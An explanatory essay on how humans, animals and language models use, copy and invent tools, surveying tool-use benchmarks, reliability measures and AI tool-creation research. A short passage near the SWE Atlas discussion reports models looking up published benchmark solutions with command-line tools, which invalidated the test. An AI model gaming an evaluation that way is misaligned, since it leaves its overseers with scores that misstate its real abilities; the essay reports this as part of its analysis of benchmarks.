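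Handaxes, which appeared about 1.7 million years ago, require more planning because the maker works both faces towards an intended shape. Later ones are thin, and to thin a handaxe without snapping it, the maker often has to grind or chip the edge first to prepare a surface for the next blow. This preparation removes very little stone and serves only to make a later step possible. In 2019, Justin Pargeter, Nada Khreisheh and Dietrich Stout reported giving 26 novices up to 90 hours of training in making such handaxes. Few people were therefore likely to learn the skill by casual trial and error.

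Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2015) had 184 people learn to strike simple stone flakes. Some had only finished flakes to study, some watched another person, and others were taught in various ways, with or without speech. People who only watched did little better than those who studied the flakes, while teaching helped a lot, especially when the teacher could talk. This makes it less likely that copying alone was enough even for the earliest stone technology, although modern volunteers are an imperfect stand-in for early humans.

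People also use tools to make other tools. A hammerstone produces a flake, the flake shapes a wooden spear, and the spear kills an animal whose bone can become another hammer. Whoever makes the flake needs to see how it will help with a job that may be several steps away. Using tools this way also makes new materials usable, such as hard wood, which nobody can shape very well with bare hands.

*Looking for Intoolligence* (2018), by the psychologists François Osiurak and Dietmar Heinke, explains human tool use mainly by technical reasoning about physical properties. A person who understands that a hard, sharp edge cuts softer material can apply this to flint and hide, steel and bread, or a broken bottle and string. Remembering the hand movements for a knife wouldn't be enough, because each of these tools needs a different grip. Studies of brain damage provide some support for this account.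 Patients with left-hemisphere damage who struggle with familiar tools also tend to struggle with mechanical puzzles involving tools they have never seen, which suggests the two abilities have something in common.

If Osiurak and Heinke are right, people draw on the same ability when they use a tool in an unfamiliar situation and when they invent one. Using and inventing tools would then be more closely related in humans than in a language model, which can call a program correctly just by reading its description.

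### The ratchet

No single person, however good at technical reasoning, could have worked out how to build a kayak or a bow from scratch. In 1993, Michael Tomasello, Ann Kruger and Hilary Ratner compared human culture to a ratchet. When somebody improves a technique, the ratchet moves forward. Others then copy the improvement accurately enough to stop the ratchet slipping back, so the next improvement starts from there. The result is cumulative culture, the build-up of techniques over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

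The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson argued in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that this is why humans can live almost anywhere. In their view, individuals aren't nearly clever enough to acquire all the information they need to survive in a single habitat. Henrich illustrates the point with Sir John Franklin's expedition, which sailed from Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone on board died. Inuit, who had lived in the region for generations, knew how to build snow houses, hunt seals through the ice and make warm clothing, but the sailors had inherited different skills.

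The Franklin expedition is evidence against the idea that human power comes from individual skill with tools. Franklin's men presumably had as much intelligence and technical reasoning as other people, and their tools were excellent but made for another environment. The case fits Gopnik's view better, because transmission turns out to be very valuable even without innovation. A good enough library of Inuit techniques might have saved some of the crew.

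### Chimpanzees and crows

Some animals make tools too. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo open underground termite nests with a stout stick and then fish for termites with a thinner stem. They first fray the end of the stem into a brush, which picks up more termites than a plain stem does. New Caledonian crows cut hooked tools from twigs and barbed ones from the edges of leaves. In a 2018 experiment, Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight of these crows short pieces that could fit together and placed food beyond the reach of any single piece. Four of the crows joined pieces to make a longer tool, and one of them later made tools from three and four pieces.

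Crows can do better than children at inventing tools. In 2002, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food from a tube. Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a similar problem in 2011, using a pipe cleaner instead of wire, and most of the younger ones didn't think to bend it. They could make the hook easily once an adult had shown them how. Biologists later found that wild New Caledonian crows bend twigs as part of ordinary tool-making, so Betty's invention was less novel than it first seemed. Even so, any human advantage in inventing tools is hard to see in four-year-olds.

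Many researchers have therefore looked for the difference between humans and other animals in how techniques spread. Chimpanzees do learn from each other. Andrew Whiten, Victoria Horner and Frans de Waal (2005) taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups a different way of using a stick to get food from the same device, and most of each group adopted the method taught to its member. But Tomasello and others have argued that apes mostly pick up techniques that each of them could have invented alone, which would mean that their techniques don't build on earlier ones. Hand-raised crows that have never seen another crow use a tool also develop some of their species' tool use.

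This argument has recently become weaker. In a study published in 2024 by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia had three months to get peanuts from a device that required several actions in order, and none succeeded. The researchers then trained one animal in each of the two groups, and within another three months 14 others had learned to use the device. These chimpanzees had learned from others what they had failed to discover themselves. Because the researchers supplied the innovation, the experiment is better evidence about how chimpanzees copy than about how they invent.

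In the same year, Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman proposed that human culture is special because it's open-ended. They argued that animal traditions may accumulate improvements but seem to reach a limit, whereas people can keep combining goals, steps and tools into new procedures. Open-endedness is difficult to test because nobody can watch a tradition long enough to be sure it has stopped developing. But it fits the evidence better than the claim that only humans copy or the claim that only humans invent.

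### Copying against understanding

Researchers who agree about the ratchet still disagree about how well people must understand a technology to improve it. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think people can improve a technology without knowing why it works, as long as they copy the better versions. Osiurak and his colleagues think technical reasoning drives much of the improvement. Both groups have used the same apparatus, a wheel with four spokes that rolls down a sloping track. Each spoke carries a sliding weight, and the wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and how they are balanced around it.

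Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) had chains of five people try to make a wheel faster. Each person had five attempts and passed on the settings and speeds of the last two to the next person. The wheels got much faster along the chains. But when the researchers asked participants to predict which of two wheels would be faster, people later in the chains did no better than those at the start. In another version of the experiment, people could also pass on a theory of how the wheel worked. This didn't make the wheels any faster, and it tended to make the next person focus on one of the two factors that affected speed and neglect the other.

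Osiurak and colleagues partially replicated this experiment in 2021 and found that, unlike in the original, understanding improved along with speed. They concluded that people who inherit a good wheel use it to learn how wheels work, and that this understanding helps them improve it. The result fits their view, but it doesn't establish that better understanding led to faster wheels, since people might simply understand wheels better after seeing faster ones.

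The two studies reach conflicting conclusions about understanding, and a wheel with four weights is much simpler than a kayak. But in both experiments people could put a wheel on the track and measure its speed, which matters more for language models than the conflict does. Even if Derex and colleagues are right that improvement doesn't require understanding, somebody still has to try variations and find out which work. A system that had only read about wheels would have no track to test them on.

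### Would most people fail the same test?

An obvious objection to Gopnik's view is that most people don't invent tools either. If a language model is merely a cultural technology because it passes on other people's inventions, then it seems most people are too.

Yiu and colleagues reply that imitation would be useless if nobody could innovate, and that most people can rely on other people's inventions because somebody is inventing. Their claim is therefore about people as a group, and it doesn't require any given person to have invented anything. In their view, people collectively invent tools and pass them on, while models only pass them on.

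That's a good answer to the objection as stated, but it makes the claim depend on what the best innovators do, so a few inventive models would be enough to refute it. It also doesn't quite match the rest of the paper, which ends by comparing machines with "the achievements of every human child". Very few children have invented a tool that anyone else uses, but nearly all of them discover things that are new to them, such as what happens when you bang an avocado with a spoon.

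In her work on creativity, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. Most people and most models fail the historical standard. Nearly everyone meets the personal one, but so would a model that worked out an unfamiliar mechanism by experimenting with it, even if its designers already knew the answer. Gopnik's criticism is much stronger if it means that models can't even discover things that are new only to them.

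People also vary more than copies of a model do, a difference missing from the objection. If a thousand people fail to improve a tool, the next one may succeed, but a thousand copies of a model are likely to fail for similar reasons. Farrell and colleagues worry that large models will be least accurate where their training data is thin or a situation is entirely new, which could make culture more uniform. As a remedy, they suggest having models with different perspectives debate and build on each other's ideas. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) likewise suggests that models could preserve the culture they learned from, but that new combinations of its parts may also "emerge, leading to substantial innovation". Such innovation is a serious possibility, because much human invention combines known parts in new ways.

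### When the model can experiment

The best evidence on personal discovery comes from Gopnik's collaborators. Psychologists have long used a blicket detector, a toy that lights up when the right objects are on it. Under one rule, any one of the right objects is enough. Under a second rule, the toy needs all of them together. Adults who only watch a demonstration tend to miss the second rule, and young children are often better at finding it. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier research found that language-model agents make the same mistake as adults. This is roughly what one would expect of a system that learned from adult writing.

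Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six language models a version with four objects and an invented word, "nexiom", in place of "blicket". The adults and models could test any combination of objects and stop when they chose. They then had to say exactly which objects were nexioms and which of two rules the machine followed, so there were 32 possible answers.

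On the "all together" rule, 34 of 51 adults got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, getting everything right in 22 of 24 attempts. Its successful attempts took about ten tests on average, compared with about eleven for successful adults. The other models did worse than the adults, some far worse, and the weakest succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" humans, but they define top humans as people who got everything right, so a model could match them only by never making a mistake.

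The experiment also tested how much it matters that people see the results of their own tests. Some people proposed tests but saw the results of tests somebody else had chosen. On the harder rule, 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of people who saw the results of their own tests and 45% of people who only watched. This supports Gopnik's emphasis on acting in the world. It also suggests why the 2023 conclusion may not apply to agents. In the earlier blicket tests, the researchers gave models a written description of data that children had produced, whereas an agent in a harness can run its own test and read the result.

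Training has also changed. Yiu and colleagues wrote about models trained mainly to predict text and adjusted with human ratings, and they acknowledged that systems trained by reinforcement learning are closer to truth-seeking. Developers now use that method heavily on language models. Farrell and colleagues may be right that scaling alone won't produce an agent, but developers aren't relying on scaling alone. The term "cultural technology" still describes where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but it is now a worse guide to what the model can find out when it has something to experiment on.

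Samiei and colleagues tested no children, though, so their results don't show whether GPT-5 explores as openly as a four-year-old. They also chose the problem, limited it to four objects, and built a nexiom machine that responded clearly to every test. But someone inventing a tool has to notice that a problem is worth solving and decide which materials to try, usually without knowing whether any will work.

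## How reliably models use the tools they are given

Most of the work that people give a language model requires it to pick the right tools from those available, supply sensible inputs and notice when something has gone wrong, but not to invent anything. Models have quickly become much better at this. On one of the largest tests, the top score rose from 62% in late 2025 to 88% in 2026, although a change in scoring explains some of the rise. But on other tests with very similar tools, the best published scores are around 50% or lower.

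### A thousand tasks on real servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks written by experts. The tasks draw on 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers, including search engines, maps, databases and code repositories. For each task, the model gets 6 to 37 tools and needs only 2 to 8 of them. The request never names a tool, so the model has to work out which ones it needs. Nearly every task requires tools from more than one server.

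In an example from Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls. They also ask for the start date and locality of their own most engaging advertising campaign from 2015 to 2023. The correct answer contains five claims, including that three campaigns tie for first place. The model GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the wrong place and told the user there was no information about them. GPT-5 found the campaigns in a database and reported the tie.

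Another language model marks each claim as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0), and a task passes if the average is at least 0.75. GLM 4.5 got two of the five claims right, for an average of 0.4, so it failed. This rule is fairly lenient, because a model can miss one claim out of four entirely and still pass.

Meta's Muse Spark did best in the paper, passing 82.2% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 78.2%. These differences are too small to rank the three models with confidence, since changing the grading model moved scores by 2 to 5 points. Scale Labs has since added newer models, and Muse Spark 1.1 now leads at 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2%.

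In earlier results from Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3%, while GPT-5 scored 44.5% and the older GPT-4o scored 7.2%. In April 2026 the company upgraded the marking model, began retrying calls that failed for temporary reasons, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 then scored 69.8%, although the model itself hadn't changed.

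### Why similar tests give much lower scores

Three other benchmarks use MCP tools. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has 231 tasks, such as planning routes, analysing shares and building 3D models, for 11 real servers with 133 tools. Programs check the results, looking up the current answer when it changes from day to day. GPT-5 did best in August 2025, when it scored 43.7%, and later scored 44.2% with a higher reasoning setting.

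*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models use personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and the office program Lark. Real accounts would have raised privacy problems, so the researchers had a language model write simulated copies of the applications from records of how the real ones respond. The copy of Lark behaved like the original in 47 of 50 cases. The benchmark has 173 tasks on 24 servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the 13 models, with an average of 38.7%.

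Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built *DynamicMCPBench* by having agents pursue goals on 121 live servers and turning the successful runs into tasks. To pass a task, a model must produce the same effects as the original run on all three of its attempts. Qwen3.7-Max, the best of 24 models, passed 51.2% of the 750 tasks.

None of the four benchmarks gives a pass rate for people. Experts solved the MCP-Atlas tasks when they wrote them, so we know the tasks are possible, but we don't know how many of them an ordinary office worker would pass with the same tools. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether people are still better at this kind of work.

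Some models took more than one of the tests, which helps to explain the different scores:

| Model | MCP-Atlas | MCP-Universe | MCP-Persona | DynamicMCPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.5% (old scoring) | 44.2% | 37.0% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 26.4% | not tested | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56.7% | not tested | not tested | 25.7% |
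| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | not tested | not tested | 50.3% |

GPT-5 scored about 44% on both MCP-Atlas and MCP-Universe, so the gap between 82% on one and 44% on the other is probably mostly due to differences between 2026 and 2025 models. The choice of models probably also affected the scores on DynamicMCPBench, which included none of the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, came last of 20 on MCP-Atlas but seventh of 24 on DynamicMCPBench.

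Model generation doesn't explain every difference in scores, though. GPT-5.4 Mini beat Haiku 4.5 by 16 points on MCP-Atlas but lost to it by 15 on DynamicMCPBench. A reversal that large suggests that tool use involves more than one skill, or that a test's settings strongly affect its results.

The choice of tasks also matters. Luo and colleagues excluded any task that models could easily do without the tools or could solve consistently within five tries. This is a sensible way to keep a test useful for a while, but it partly guaranteed low scores.

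Partial credit also raises scores considerably. On Luo and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 62.8% when each check counts separately and 44.2% when only complete successes count. The MCP-Persona figures are averages of partial credit, so they make models look more reliable than they are. Only about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's tasks scored above 0.8.

Models also rely on the descriptions that come with the tools, and these are often poor. Kamiński and colleagues cite a study that found at least one fault in 97% of MCP tool descriptions. Schlapbach argues that descriptions should state how a tool can fail and which other tools it depends on, which the standard doesn't currently require. But better documentation doesn't fully solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 more detailed guides, its score rose from 27.7% to 33.0% on Lark but fell from 31.3% to 28.1% on the social network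 Rednote.

Finally, some tasks are faulty. In DynamicMCPBench, 104 of the 750 tasks had requirements that even the original successful run didn't reliably meet, and leaving them out raised every model's score by about six points. The test also replays recorded responses from the servers, so a model that finds a route the original agent never took gets an error message. People who reviewed one model's results agreed with about 95% of the passes but much less often with the failures. So the best models can probably do somewhat more than 51% of these tasks.

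### Customers, command lines and desktops

Other tests involve more than looking things up. In tau-bench, which the software company Sierra introduced in 2024, a model handles customer service for a shop or an airline, following a written policy and using tools that change orders and bookings. Another model plays the customer, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The successor, tau²-bench, adds a telephone company and gives the customer tools as well, so the model may have to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telephone tasks.

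A model can give a good answer and still fail a test. In one airline task, the policy didn't allow changes to the cheapest tickets, so the designers expected the agent to refuse. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy did allow cabin upgrades, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. This counted as a failure because the designers hadn't anticipated it.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job, such as repairing a broken program, then runs tests on the result. In early 2026 the best agents completed less than 65% of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. By September OpenAI was reporting results on version 4.0, so figures from different months may cover different tasks.

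OSWorld tests whether a model can operate an ordinary desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, and is one of the few benchmarks with a human comparison. In the original 2024 version, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score isn't comparable with the human figure, which comes from the original version of the test. OpenAI also estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

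The newest results are for office work. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments that gives partial credit (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). However, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. A week later, Koc (2026) reported in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that even the best agents still fall short on everyday tasks modelled on people's real requests to AI.

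Independent evaluators also find many failures. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* combines tests from fields such as finance and software into one index. On 6 October 2026, the highest score was 68.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 63.1%.

Models sometimes use tools well enough to invalidate a test. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of coding benchmarks, needed new data because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started using command-line programs to look up the published solutions. Looking up the solutions was competent tool use, but not the skill the researchers wanted to measure.

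### What goes wrong

Bandi and colleagues had an automatic system sort about 6,900 failures on MCP-Atlas. In most of them, the model misunderstood the task or mishandled what the tools had given it. The other 36.7% were mistakes in calling tools, such as choosing the wrong tool, giving it malformed inputs, failing to recover from an error message, or never calling a tool at all.

The most common failure was stopping too early, which made up 18.7% of the total. In these cases, a model answers only the first half of a request or stops gathering evidence before it has enough. Misunderstanding the task made up 15.1%, and combining the results wrongly 12.0%. In another 7.6%, the tool returned the right information and the model misread it, as it would if it reported a single winner from the three tied campaigns.

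The mix of failures changes as models improve. Claude Opus 4.7 more often keeps going long enough to collect the evidence than Opus 4.6 did, but it also more often combines the results wrongly. Early stopping fell from 36.3% of failures to 3.8%, while wrongly combined results rose from 8.7% to 25.0%. Because the total number of failures also fell, the change is clearer per 100 tasks. Opus 4.6 stopped too early on about eight and combined results wrongly on two, while Opus 4.7 stopped too early on fewer than one and combined results wrongly on about five.

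A model that reasons well can also fail because it doesn't use its tools. OpenAI's o3 Pro was a leading model for mathematics and code, but it passed only 44.5% of the MCP-Atlas tasks. In 40% of its failures it called no tools, even though the tasks required information it couldn't have had without them.

Personal applications add another difficulty because people leave out whatever seems obvious to them. In one MCP-Persona task, the user asks the agent to tell a supervisor, Song Ke, that the user is ill. The user doesn't say which messaging application to use, but Song Ke's details are in Lark. The agent sent the message through a different application to a recipient it had made up, then stopped. In another task, the calendar requires a colleague's internal identifier, but the agent has only her phone number. A tool can convert the number into the identifier, but weaker models often skip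 it and enter the phone number or invent an identifier.

Atomicwork (2026) tried to measure how well models find the right tools separately from how well they complete the task. The company, which sells AI for IT departments and so has an interest in the result, built 89 service-desk tasks around 42 imitation software systems. Grok 4.5 found the right tools 83.0% of the time but was among the worst at completing tasks. Claude Opus 5 was the worst at finding tools, at 70.2%, but the best at using them, completing 63.5% of tasks once it had the right ones. No model completed more than 50.56% of tasks overall. Models often accepted the first plausible explanation of a fault without checking it, or fixed the fault but left related records out of date.

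### How errors compound

Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If a task takes n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%, so an improvement that would be hard to notice on any single step more than doubles the agent's chance of finishing.

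Across all the models in DynamicMCPBench, Kamiński and colleagues found that success fell from 39% on tasks needing one or two tools in sequence to 23% on those needing three or four and 13% on those needing five or more. A constant error rate per tool would produce a steeper fall. If the shortest tasks average one and a half tools, success would drop to about 11% at three and a half tools, about half the observed rate. Part of the difference comes from averaging strong and weak models together, since the strong ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

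A similar calculation is possible for MCP-Atlas, where the experts' solutions take 9.8 calls on average. Muse Spark's score of 82.2% would imply that it gets about 98% of its calls right, which would give it only a 14% chance of completing a 100-call task. This estimate is too low, because agents can notice and repair many of their mistakes.

If an agent makes an error on each step with probability q and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its chance of completing a task of n steps is (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-step task, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Improving an agent's ability to recover can therefore help as much as making it more accurate.

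However, r depends heavily on the kind of error. An agent that misspells a city gets an error message and can try again, but when it misreads a table, nothing prompts it to look again, and every later step builds on the mistake. Some errors, such as sending a private message to the wrong person, can't be undone even when the agent notices them. The most common failures among the strongest models are now mostly ones that produce no error message, which makes recovery less likely.

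The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly, when in fact they cluster. An agent that makes no mistakes on 90% of tasks but gets only 90% of its steps right on the other 10% still averages 99% per step. Over 100 steps, it completes about 90% of its tasks, rather than the 37% the formula gives, because all its errors fall on the same 10% of tasks. So we can't predict success on long tasks from the error rate per step unless we also know how errors cluster and how many the agent repairs.

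### Succeeding every time

Clustering also matters to anyone who wants to use an agent for the same job every day. As Narayanan pointed out, an agent that always fails on the same tasks is much more useful than one that fails unpredictably, but an ordinary pass rate can't distinguish the two. Suppose both pass 80% of tasks on a single attempt. If they have to succeed at a task four times in a row, the predictable agent still passes 80% of tasks, while the unpredictable one has only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) on each.

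To measure reliability, researchers run each task several times and count it only if every attempt succeeds. Tau-bench introduced this measure as pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. GPT-4o completed about 60% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks and attempts, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight.

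The strongest models in DynamicMCPBench look much more consistent. Their scores for succeeding on a single attempt are only 7 or 8 points higher than for succeeding on all three, so Qwen3.7-Max must have completed about 59% of tasks on a typical attempt. If its failures were random, it would have completed only about 20% of tasks three times in a row. It completed 51%, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time. The benchmark may exaggerate this consistency, because it replays server responses that would vary on live servers and includes faulty tasks that fail every time. Still, the results are much closer to those of the predictable agent than the unpredictable one.

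The new Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, according to OpenAI figures published in IBTimes UK. Its score on a single attempt could be from 62.5%, if it fails the same questions every time, to about 91%, if its failures are random. Companies would usually prefer to advertise the single-attempt score, so it's good to see the stricter figure.

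For some jobs, an agent only needs to succeed once in several attempts. If it has an 80% chance on each attempt, four attempts will almost certainly produce a correct result, which is enough if somebody can recognise it. Repeated attempts suit programming, where automatic tests can pick out the version that works, but not customer service, where the agent may already have cancelled a customer's flight on its first attempt.

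### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how their success rate falls as the human time increases. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may work much faster.

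In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR later put the horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

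A 50% success rate is too low for most purposes, so METR also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. In late 2025 it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a shorter 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes, so which model is better depends on how often the user can tolerate failure.

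The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, which is the pⁿ formula with minutes as the steps. The 50% horizon would then always be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was more than ten times as long. The model failed on some fairly short tasks and succeeded on some very long ones, so a task's length alone is a poor guide to whether the model can do it.

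METR has attached caveats to its figures for 2026. It first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March it corrected a modelling problem, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few long tasks, and in June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. It's fairly clear that horizons have grown from minutes to many hours, but the estimates for the newest models are too uncertain to rank them.

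Even a precise horizon would apply mainly to tasks like METR's, where the goal is clear, a computer can check the result and nobody else is involved. The people METR timed were also new to their projects. Someone who already knows a codebase can often fix a problem in it several times faster, so a task METR counts as two hours might take them less than half an hour.

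## Whether models make tools that they and others can reuse

In tool creation, a language model writes a program or procedure that it or another model can call again on later tasks, much as programmers keep scripts from earlier jobs to work faster. Models are now fairly good at this when someone asks for a tool, lets them test it and keeps the result. There is much less evidence that they make tools on their own initiative, or that their tools build on one another unless people choose which to keep.

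### From a script to a tool

Suppose the manager who asked which engineers had overspent their travel budget comes back three months later with the same question about the sales team. The agent first has to notice that it's the same job. It can then turn its old script into a function, with the details that changed as inputs:

```
def over_budget(team, quarter):
    """List team members who spent more on travel than their level allows."""
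    over = []
    for person in get_team_members(team):
        items = get_expenses(person["id"], quarter)
        spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
        if spent > get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]:
            over.append(person["name"])
    return over
```

Choosing the inputs takes some judgement. If the agent hard-codes "Q3" in the function, nobody can use it for the next quarter. If it adds ten options that nobody needs, the next agent is more likely to set one wrongly.

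Next, the agent tests the function on cases where it knows the answer, including edge cases such as an empty team or a person who spent exactly the limit. It then stores the function with a schema and a description. A later agent with a question about travel spending searches the stored descriptions, finds this one and calls the function without reading the code. If the description is vague, it can be impossible for later agents to find the function, even if the function works well.

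Researchers built several systems of this kind in 2023. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Tianle Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 write a function from a few solved examples that a cheaper model could then use on similar problems. CREATOR, by Cheng Qian and colleagues, separated writing a tool from deciding how to apply it to a particular problem. Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs for jobs such as making a pickaxe. It kept the programs that worked, looked them up by their descriptions and combined them into more complicated ones. In all three systems, the designers had laid out the procedure in advance.

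### Making tools from a vague request

Programming tests often tell the model exactly what inputs and outputs a function should have. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models only a description of what a set of tools was for. They started from 86 existing MCP servers, which offered 508 tools for work such as managing files, planning trips and analysing data. For each server, the model had to decide which tools were needed, write their schemas, and write a server that ran them.

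The researchers first checked whether each new server started, how closely its schemas matched the originals, and whether its tools passed a set of tests, some with invalid or extreme inputs. They then gave the tools to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and compared its success on the benchmark's tasks with its success using the original tools. Because the same model used every set of tools, a low score was more likely to result from how the tools were made.

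Each model made its tools under two conditions, one with a single attempt and the other with up to ten steps to run and repair its code.

| Model | Servers that ran, single attempt | Servers that ran, with repairs | Task score, single attempt | Task score, with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 94.1% | 0.372 | 0.604 |
| Kimi K2 | 37.2% | 97.6% | 0.215 | 0.585 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 97.7% | 0.103 | 0.581 |
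| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1.2% | 96.4% | 0.012 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0% | 32.6% | 0.000 | 0.181 |

Repairs greatly improved the results. Claude Haiku 3.5, an old and small model, almost never produced a working server in one attempt, but with repairs its tools were more useful than the ones GPT-5.1 wrote in a single attempt. The single-attempt scores are therefore a poor measure of what these models can make in practice, where an agent can usually run its code.

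Even with repairs, only about a quarter of GPT-5.1's tools passed the strict tests with invalid and extreme inputs, and no model did much better. So a tool can work on ordinary tasks and seem finished to the agent that made it, but break when someone else uses it slightly differently. That's a bigger problem for a shared tool than for a script that one agent runs once.

People had already built every server in the benchmark, and many came from public sources such as GitHub, so models may have seen some of the code in training. The results show that models can often rebuild a useful set of tools from its purpose, which falls far short of inventing a new tool. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

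### Training a toolmaker on its own tools

In most of these systems, the model that writes a tool gets no feedback on whether anybody could use it. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* with a training method called SMITH. They applied it mainly to a version of Qwen3 that is small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

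Half of the training consists of building tools. The model gets four solved examples of a type of problem, such as converting numbers between bases, and writes a function and a schema. The researchers then test the tool on 16 harder questions, so a function that only fits the examples will score badly.

In the other half of the training, the model has to answer a question by using a tool. It usually sees the schema of a suitable tool from an earlier attempt and the schemas of two irrelevant ones, but never the code behind them. If the model writes confusing schemas, it will do worse at this half. The method gives separate rewards for correct answers, tools that work, and tools that another language model rates highly.

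Tam and colleagues tested the trained model on ten types of problem that weren't in its training. It got 79.9% right, compared with 55.7% for the original model reasoning without tools and 58.3% for the original model writing its own tools with a simple procedure. The training clearly helped, but its advantage over the best alternative was small. CRAFT, an earlier system that uses a more elaborate procedure and no extra training, got 76.5% right with the same original model.

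The tools also helped models that hadn't written them. A 350-million-parameter model from a different family solved 11.6% of problems of the same new types on its own and 42.9% with tools from the SMITH model. It solved 23.4% with tools from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and 41.5% with tools from an untrained 30-billion-parameter model. So one capable model can make tools for many weaker ones. But the small model still got almost nothing right on questions about very large tables or pictures, whichever model had written its tools.

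A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, also did better with the smaller model's tools than with its own, averaging 76.6% rather than 70.2% across 25 sets of problems. About a quarter of this gain came from the test with very large tables, where the larger model's own tools had almost completely failed.

The researchers also trained one model to make tools and another to use them. In a comparison on the new types of problem, the two together got 58.9%, while the model trained to do both got 78.3%. This suggests that using tools helps a model learn to make better ones. SMITH training also raised scores on a separate test with tools that other people had written, from 43.3% to 55.8% for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. We can't attribute this improvement to making tools, though, because half of the training was practice at using them.

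These results come from a favourable setting, because the training problems had exact answers that a program could check and every tool was a single function. The researchers did not ask programmers whether they would want to use the tools, and did not train any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### When a tool repays its cost

Whether a tool is worth making depends on how often somebody will use it. If making it costs C tokens, each use costs u, and solving a case directly costs d, then the tool breaks even after

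n = C / (d − u)

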